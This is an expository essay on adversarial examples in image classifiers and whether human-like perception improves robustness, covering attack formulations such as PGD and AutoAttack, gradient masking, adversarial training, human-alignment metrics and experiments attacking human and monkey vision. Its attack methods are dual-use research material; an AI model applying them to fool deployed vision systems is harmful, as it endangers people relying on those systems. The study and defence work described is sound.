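# Does Human-Like Perception Make AI Systems Safer?

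## What human-like perception and robustness mean, and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a number for its confidence. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn pixel values into a label through many layers of arithmetic. Developers set the numbers in those layers, called weights, by training the network on large collections of labelled photographs. The best known collection is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories in its standard version. The best networks match or exceed people's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they can fail when a picture is changed in ways a person barely notices.

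Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the pixel values by .007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, after calculating whether to raise or lower each one. The altered image looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Such alterations can also work in the physical world. An OpenAI overview of adversarial example research describes a picture of a washer that a classifier still labelled "safe" after someone had printed it on plain paper and photographed the print with a phone.

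An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong while a person's judgment stays the same. If models fail because they react to things people ignore, then a model that perceives more as people do should fail less often. Does such a model fail less often, and would that make it safer?

"Safer" covers at least three different hopes here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that a system will make fewer perceptual errors, so that a car's camera system doesn't miss a pedestrian in unusual light. The second concerns values. A system that sorts situations into roughly the categories people use might more readily learn what they want from it and what they would object to. The third concerns oversight. People might more easily predict, notice and correct the mistakes of a machine that perceives the world as they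 do. These hopes can conflict, because a machine that errs exactly where people err is easy to understand, but a human checker will tend to miss the same errors.

The word "alignment" has two meanings here. Vision researchers speak of representational alignment, the degree to which two systems judge the same items similar and dissimilar. People who work on AI safety mostly mean value alignment, the agreement of an AI system's goals and conduct with what people want or approve of. Representational alignment doesn't imply value alignment, since a network can group animals as people do without having any goals.

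### Worst cases and natural shifts

Finding an adversarial example is a search problem. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L$ is the number that training pushes down, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\; y)$$

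The condition under the "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the altered image. A common budget is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

Goodfellow and colleagues did the search in a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and moved each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. They argued that such small changes matter because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, the right pattern of changes shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel, so training on it helps little. Networks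 they trained on noisy handwritten digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial ones.

The formula uses the budget as a rough substitute for human judgment. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) intended the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed an 8/255 budget many times over, though hardly anyone would notice the shift.

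Worst-case robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has optimised, within a stated limit, to cause errors. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two follow the gradient in many steps and adjust their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's predicted label. Square Attack uses the model's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images instead of gradients. An image counts towards the model's accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

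*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Results under attack can be compared only at the same budget. The ImageNet leaderboard uses 4/255, while Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, went no higher than 1/255 because a larger budget would have reduced the accuracy of many models in their mixed group to zero, leaving no way to tell those models apart.

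Robustness to natural shift is accuracy on unaltered or ordinarily degraded inputs that differ from the training data, with no attacker choosing the change. A standard test for unaltered photographs is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet categories and deleted every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks, a widely used design, classified correctly or came close to classifying correctly. They then picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 downloads remained after the network filter, and 80 made the final set. The full set has 7,500 photographs. The team estimated that the graduate students who worked on it got about 90% right. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2%. Researchers call these pictures natural adversarial examples,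 a slightly misleading name because nobody has altered them and no attacker is involved.

The usual test for degraded images is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five severities. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines a model's score for each corruption as the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The overall score is the average of the 15 results. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

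Researchers disagree about how closely the two kinds of robustness are linked. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues from theory and experiments that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two forms of the same phenomenon, so reducing one should reduce the other. A result from Hendrycks and Dietterich fits this only loosely, since a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations. The link seems not to hold on ImageNet-A, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that an attacker's small pixel changes resemble noise but are unlike a change such as putting a dragonfly in an unusual setting.

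### Training against attacks, and tests that flatter

The main defence against worst-case inputs is adversarial training: developers attack the model while it learns and train it on the resulting adversarial examples, with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

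where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training on the attacked images. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The method works, at a price. Bunzel found defended models on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, depending on the dataset and budget. Adversarial training takes nothing from human perception beyond the choice of budget, which makes it the natural rival for any remedy based on human-likeness.

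Attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, a property of a model that keeps attacks from finding errors that are there. Croce and Hein describe a case caused by rounding. A classifier converts raw scores into probabilities, and if the raw scores are large enough, the computer rounds the top probability to exactly one. The computed gradient is then zero for nearly every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model with this defect and divided its raw scores by a constant. This changed none of the model's decisions, so its real robustness stayed the same, but PGD began to find the errors. Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven brain-inspired networks of the VOne family, whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex, because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them.

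An adaptive attack is a robustness test designed for the particular defence under examination. The need for such tests became clear early with defensive distillation, a defence reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, both with and without distillation. Four years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, since an unusual defence may need an attack that the set doesn't include. Because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, any robustness figure obtained by running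 attacks is an upper limit, and a figure from a single stock attack on a novel architecture is the least trustworthy.

### Measuring likeness to human vision

The most direct way to compare a network with people is to find out what each treats as similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that belongs least with the others. A classifier cannot do this task directly, so researchers derive its choice from its internal activity. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used the common method for networks that do not answer in words. The network represents each picture as a list of numbers. Researchers find the two pictures whose lists are most similar and count the third as the network's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which the network and the person pick the same picture. Random guessing would score one in three.

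People can also judge how similar pictures are, pair by pair, which gives a distance for each pair. In representational similarity analysis, researchers put these distances in a table, build the same kind of table from the network's activity, and check how closely the two tables match. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports such a comparison with judgments from four participants, in which networks with untrained weights matched least closely.

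Neural predictivity measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same images. Researchers typically fit a weighted sum of the network's activity to each recorded response, then test the fit on images they held back. The best-known collection of such tests is Brain-Score. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes its neural part as covering four areas of the primate visual system: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, V2, V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. A behavioural part compares a model's choices and errors with those of people and monkeys. The overall score is the plain average of these two parts. An engineering part records measures such as ImageNet accuracy but does not count towards the overall score.

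A high neural score is weaker evidence than it looks, because fitting so many weights gives the researcher a lot of freedom. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that this freedom can hide important differences between systems, as can averaging over large parts of the brain or over many pictures. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a trained network and a network with random weights predicted brain responses about equally well. The prediction score alone did not reveal that the two networks captured different components of the response.

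Then there are mistakes. Two observers can each get 80% of pictures right and fail on quite different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to catch this: how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

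Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two independent observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would reach by chance, $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A kappa of 1 means the errors fall on the same pictures, and 0 means they overlap no more than expected by chance.

When Geirhos and colleagues tested silhouettes, objects filled in with solid black, people averaged 0.75 accuracy and networks 0.54. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If a person and a network with these accuracies agreed on 64% of the pictures, kappa would be (0.64 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.25. Because their accuracies differ, they can agree on at most 79% of pictures, which caps kappa at about 0.56 rather than 1.

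Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) emphasize that cap in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They show that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the share of answers that one copies from the other while answering independently on the rest. When accuracies differ, a network that outperforms people may get a lower kappa simply because it makes fewer errors. The measure is also noisy. With 400 trials, its 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, roughly the whole difference between people and machines in a leading benchmark. When Klein and colleagues added intervals to published results, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

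Shape bias is a narrower behavioural measure. Researchers put the surface texture of one class of object on the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat, and count how often a person or model classifies the image by its shape. People mostly go by shape.

Each of these scores needs a noise ceiling, which is the best score a model could reach given how much people disagree with one another. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues measured an average kappa of .331 between one person and another, so a network that scored .30 against people would be doing very well, even though the theoretical maximum is 1. Researchers commonly estimate a ceiling by predicting each participant's answers from those of the other participants. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with 17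 adversarially robust classifiers on images generated to make other robust classifiers disagree. Participants chose between two labels. The classifiers matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, and other participants matched it 81.3%. Guessing would match it 50% of the time, so the classifiers covered a little over half the distance from chance to the human level.

### Where the measures disagree

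A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was built to resemble the primate visual system, led Brain-Score when Geirhos and colleagues examined it. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, its errors had a kappa of .066 with people's, compared with .068 for ResNet-50, a standard network with no such biological design, and .080 for the much older AlexNet. CORnet-S's errors were much more like ResNet-50's than people's, with a kappa of .711 between the two networks.

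Some later models come much closer. On a set of deliberately difficult distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between .15 and .45 for models against people. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on silhouettes and found 34 of them more accurate than the human observers. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also reached the level of consistency that people have with one another; the other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. The test had only 80 pictures, and given what Klein and colleagues found about small samples, the claim of parity for those four is tentative. The same models ranked differently on other tasks. Rank correlations between tasks ran from 0.15 to 0.62, and DINOv2, the image encoder whose colour groupings were most like people's, ranked in the middle at grouping objects.

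In the broadest comparison, Ahlert and colleagues examined 80 models that had scores on all 69 measures. The average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some neural and behavioural scores were negatively correlated. Odd-one-out agreement, a behavioural measure, correlated more strongly with V1 scores than with other behavioural scores. They infer that, if the measures are sound, likeness to human perception has several separate dimensions. That is probably right, but noise must explain part of the low average correlation. Two unreliable measures of the same thing also correlate weakly, and error consistency, at least, is unreliable at the sample sizes in use.

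Averaging the scores does not solve this problem. The two models at the top of Brain-Score when Ahlert and colleagues wrote ranked only 71st and 75th on its neural part. Behavioural scores vary more between models, so they largely determine the overall ranking; they account for 95.25% of the variance in the total, against 33.33% for the neural scores. Anyone who uses the total to test whether "brain-like" networks are more robust is therefore mostly testing behavioural similarity. For this reason, Hoak and colleagues analysed the categories separately and also checked 105 benchmarks individually. In every category, higher scores on some benchmarks were associated with higher robustness, and higher scores on others with lower robustness.

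## Why seeing as people do should prevent errors, and how robust people are

A short argument links human-like perception to robustness. Write $h(x)$ for the label a person gives an image $x$, and $f(x)$ for a model's label. Suppose an attacker finds a change $\delta$ that leaves the person's judgment alone, so that $h(x+\delta) = h(x)$. If the model's label equals the person's on every possible image, then

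$$f(x+\delta) = h(x+\delta) = h(x) = f(x)$$

and the attack doesn't move the model either. This holds for any kind of change and any budget.

The argument can establish robustness only up to the human level. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. It rejects the common definition, which requires a departure from human judgment, because under that definition nobody could make an adversarial example for a person. A model that matched a person everywhere would also make every mistake that an attacker could cause the person to make. There is also no single $h$ to match, since people disagree with one another, and one person may answer differently after a glimpse than after a long look. The value of the argument therefore depends on how closely the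 model has to match people and on how robust people are.

### From vision to values

Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher who has built a defence inspired by biological vision, gave a broader version of the argument in 2024. He argued that people label what they see with ease but can't write down the function they use to do it, so developers collect examples of those labels and train a network to reproduce them. The network's labels usually match people's on new photographs, and even under heavy random noise. Adversarial attacks show that the network is still badly wrong on some images. These make up such a small share of all possible images that random testing almost never finds one, yet there are so many of them that an attacker can find one whenever he looks.

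Fort thinks that giving AI systems human values is a similar problem to making them see as people do. Values are also implicit, and developers also convey them by crude and indirect means. A fixed set of test questions measures typical behaviour, so it can miss failures that an active opponent would find. He likens adversarial training, which removes wrong labels one at a time, to the guardrails on chatbots that users routinely get around. Because vision is the more constrained problem and has established benchmarks, he concludes that researchers should use it as a proving ground. He also concludes that they will have to solve it on the way to aligning more general systems.

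The analogy between copying human vision and copying human values is strongest on testing and weaker on what developers are copying. Anyone can tell in a second whether a picture still shows a tortoise, and nearly everyone will agree. No check that quick or widely accepted exists for whether a plan respects what people value. Failure to copy vision is therefore a bad sign for copying values, but success would be a much weaker good sign. Whether human-like concepts help a system learn values needs separate experiments.

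### Why near-agreement is not enough

No real model will match a person on every possible image. It may match on almost all of them, but putting numbers to the point Goodfellow and colleagues made about linear models suggests that this isn't good enough.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Now change every number by 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. If the directions of the changes are random, the score typically moves by

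$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015$$

If an attacker who knows the weights chooses the directions, it moves by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

No pixel has changed by more than before, but the score has moved about 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

If a picture of a cat scores 0.1, random changes of this size would have to add up to about 66 times their typical effect to change the answer to "dog", and the probability of that is below one in $10^{900}$. An attacker can change the answer by altering about one number in six. A person and this model could therefore agree on the picture, and on every noisy copy that anyone will ever test, and still disagree under attack. This is the simplest form of Fort's rare but numerous failure. So a high score for likeness to people on ordinary photographs,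 however carefully measured, is no evidence about inputs that an attacker has chosen. The gap also widens with resolution, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of inputs and doubles the ratio.

Real networks are not linear, and training can make them less sensitive in directions that don't matter, so the figure of 388 is not an estimate for any actual system. But the arithmetic isn't specific to machines, since eyes also send the brain a very large number of signals. If people resist this kind of attack, something in how they process those signals must prevent the small effects from adding up.

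### Features that people ignore

Many small effects can add up only if the model responds to them. In the best-known explanation of why it would, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models learn patterns that really do predict the label but that people ignore.

In their framework a feature is any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. With two classes, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

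$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot g(x)\,\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the image are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. An attacker can then fool the network by reversing the faint pattern without altering the ears and tails.

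Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, chosen at random, and then relabelling the image with that class. To a person, the images look almost unchanged but have the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The new network can't have learned this from the visible objects, because they had no systematic relation to the labels.

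A follow-up by another researcher found that the alterations leaked a little visible information about the new class. A second version of the experiment addresses this problem by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled cats. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would do worse than chance on the real test, but the network scored 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

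The team also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set in which, as nearly as they could arrange, only the features used by an adversarially trained network predicted the labels. To make each image, they started from an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until the network responded to it as it did to a chosen training image, and gave it that image's label. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. When they built the set with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness.

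If this account is right, it is the best argument for making models more human-like. Vulnerability is then a mismatch between the features that predict labels and the features people attend to. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that to get robust and interpretable models, developers must build human priors, or preferences about features, into training. But the features this training discards carry real information. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, asks whether people would use such features themselves if they could see them. If they would, a model that relies on them is not making a mistake about the world, and training it to be more human-like deprives it of evidence. That could do more harm than good in a system that no one is likely to attack.

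The account doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention some, built by another researcher, that exploit no useful feature. A network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Teaching a model which features people use would not obviously remove them.

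### A rival cause: too many features in too little space

Another explanation puts the cause inside the network. A layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often think of each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more features if it lets the directions overlap somewhat, an arrangement called superposition. The price is interference. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

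$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction. The second term is the unwanted contribution of the other features. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the term stays small. An attacker can activate a great many overlapping features slightly, each in the direction that helps, and the sum becomes large. It's the linear example again, one level up.

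Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and they controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rarely each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, ResNet-18, they had only indirect measures. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activity down into separate features. It reconstructed the activity of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less overlap between features. Multi-step attacks also activated about 2.8 times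 as many features as clean images did in the classifier's last stage (351 against 126).

The evidence is weakest on causation because Gorton and Lewis, as they acknowledge, had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They narrowed the layer just before the final decision, which forces the classes to share space. In a small artificial task, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps alone, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more similar. Attacks on image classifiers with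 a narrowed layer also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they offer it as a complement to other explanations.

The relabelling experiment doesn't settle which account is right, because Gorton and Lewis can also explain it. They argue that attacks carry interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a network trained on attacked images still learns something useful. But the accounts differ considerably in how much they imply human-likeness would help. On the first, a model that used only the features people use would lose most of its vulnerability. On the second, a model could use exactly those features, and group objects exactly as people do, but still be vulnerable because it packs the features into too little capacity. Robustness would then require more capacity or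 fewer features, whether or not the resulting model resembled a person. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that nobody has measured, so human-like features are likely to reduce vulnerability but not eliminate it.

### Attacks on people

The argument from identical functions also works only if human perception is worth copying. Experimenters can't compute gradients through a human brain, so they make images that fool neural networks and test whether those images also fool people.

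Elsayed and colleagues ran the first careful test. They modified ten networks to blur pictures as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then attacked all ten at once. The budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the change. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures carried the same alteration turned upside down, which is just as large but has almost no effect on networks. People made more errors on the attacked pictures than on the clean pictures or the controls. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance.

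The pictures generally didn't fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. Feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to act after a glimpse, may make people robust, or people may still be vulnerable, but to different attacks from those that work on networks without such connections. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and unhurried human vision would be a model of robustness worth copying only if the first is.

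Part of the effect may also be due to alterations that simply covered up useful detail. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people given unlimited time on the cat-and-dog task still made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of controls.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and setting no time limit. About 390 people took part in each. In one, they saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They favoured the first when asked which looked more like a cat and the second when asked which looked more like a truck. Since only the question changed, general damage to the picture can't explain the preference. With the smallest changes, people chose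 as the attacker intended on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to make the images.

The effect is reliable, but it shifted people's leanings without making them mistake what the picture showed. When they simply had to classify single images, they made few errors even at 16/255, whereas the network's answer flipped. The study also gives little support to the idea that people and networks share weaknesses because they are built alike. People found images made with self-attention networks, which are not based on the visual system, more convincing than images made with convolutional networks, which partly are. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest instead that people and machines are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images.

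Some studies find more agreement by asking a different question. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had people guess which label a machine would give an image, and most did better than chance. But people can work out how a machine might mislabel an image without seeing it that way themselves, so this is stronger evidence that they can anticipate machine errors than that they share them.

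### Images that robust networks make

These attacks were made mainly with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks and got much stronger results. They measured the size of a change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and their main limit was 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, that is about 20/255 per color value. Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 don't impair people's ability to recognize the image.

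The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes computed from a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected their answers. With changes of the same size computed from a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, within the same budget, had no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain these errors, although it did explain those of Elsayed's subjects.

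Changing a picture this much may be an efficient way of drawing a different animal rather than an attack on people. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already warned about large budgets, citing an argument that above an L2 norm of about 20, anyone can change what people see by pasting in a new object, with no model of vision. A budget of 30 exceeds that threshold, but the effect began well below it. At a budget of 9, or roughly 6/255 per pixel value, the best network's changes passed a 10% success rate at getting people to choose the intended animal. People's labels seem to change gradually, and people needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did to be equally disrupted.

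Gaziv and colleagues conclude that robust networks have largely closed the gap with people in sensitivity to small changes. This slightly overstates the case, since an attack can transfer between two systems that agree only in part. Reznik and colleagues compared people with robust classifiers on images made so that two of four other robust classifiers would disagree. On the images where it was one of the pair, each of these four matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority view of other participants matched them on 85.0% to 86.8%. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. But the four did not have to score equally, and none stood out as a classifier that shared people's boundaries would have.

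### Attacks on neurons

Experimenters can get closer to a direct attack in monkeys. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), fitted a network to the recordings, attacked the network, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures. They used the new responses to improve the fit, and repeated the cycle over six days. For each site, they measured the largest change in response that a small change to a picture could cause, relative to how much the response normally varies between pictures.

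The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The true sensitivity of the monkey's neurons can only be higher, because the attackers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the monkey. An L2 change of 2.5, less than 2/255 per pixel value, was roughly enough for a site to respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. At a budget of 1, people trying to tell altered from unaltered pictures were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

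This left Guo and colleagues with a puzzle, because monkeys and people seem to see robustly with neurons that are not robust. Either primate vision is more fragile than anyone had noticed, or some later stage corrects the errors. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that the puzzle rests on a false premise. They argue that if many neurons together encode what an object is, disturbing one of them need not disturb recognition, and that robust parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust whole. They are right that the recordings do not show what the monkey saw. But the result still weakens the case that copying the responses of individual neurons will by itself produce a robust machine, since networks trained against attacks were already as robust as those neurons.

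Later work moved from single sites to small groups. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used barely visible changes to images to push the activity of about ten IT sites in three monkeys in chosen directions. The typical shift was 2.7 times the normal variation, and unintended shifts were much smaller. Ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, and the experimenters measured neural activity while the monkeys held their gaze, without testing what they recognised.

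By contrast, *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of three people who looked at 40 ordinary pictures and at altered versions that fooled AlexNet. Activity in the visual cortex matched what people perceived, so altered pictures that looked normal produced patterns similar to those for the originals. Activity in AlexNet's inner layers did not match its answers in this way. However, the scans pooled the activity of many neurons, and the pictures were altered to fool AlexNet. Pictures altered to fool the brain might produce different brain activity.

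### Whether a general small attack on people exists

Fort accepts that some attacks on networks also work on people who get only a glimpse of the image. Other researchers suspect that small changes could also make a person with time to look mistake a cat for a rocket, and that these changes would turn up if anyone could compute gradients through a brain as they do through a network. Fort thinks this search would fail because such changes generally don't exist.

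In theory, however, people should have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks. Ford and colleagues claim that adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors on noisy images. Veerabadran and colleagues note that this claim applies to any classifier, human or machine, and people do make such errors.

The most direct estimate of human accuracy at a standard attack budget comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of networks on it to learn how robustness grows with computing power. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and the trend levelled off near 90%. They then asked a small group of people to label the attacked images that had fooled this model, and estimated from the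 answers that people would also score only about 90% on the full attacked test set.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the attack changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a model with perfect human vision would be marked wrong for labelling it correctly. One could equally say that the attack fooled people. Either way, 100% is the wrong target for a human-like model on this test. If their estimate carries over to attacks on other models, the current leader on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, is about 15 points short of people, not 25. But the estimate may overstate how robust people are, because the attacker optimised the images against a network rather than a human viewer. A failed or borrowed attack sets only an upper limit on robustness, for people as well as machines.

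Much of the dispute is about which changes count as small. On full-size photographs, changes of up to 16/255 generated using ordinary networks sway people's preferences but rarely change their labels, while changes averaging about 20/255 generated using robust networks change most labels. Fort's view still stands for changes too faint to see. It looks doubtful for the larger ones, unless a picture that people now call a dog is said to have become a picture of a dog, which would make his claim true by definition. People are clearly far more robust than standard networks, which is reason enough to imitate them, but nobody has yet attacked human perception as intensively as researchers attack networks. Guo and colleagues propose doing so by applying their cycle of fitting, attacking and refitting to what people report seeing. In the monkey, the cycle made the faintest attacks 2.7 times as effective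 on the sixth day as on the second.

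## Building features of the eye and early visual cortex into networks

Small changes to a picture mislead people far less than they mislead standard networks, but it isn't clear which part of human vision explains the difference. Researchers trying to copy human vision have mostly started with the eye and V1, which neuroscientists have measured in the most detail. An attacker's pattern also enters the system at these stages, so the right processing there might weaken it before later layers can respond.

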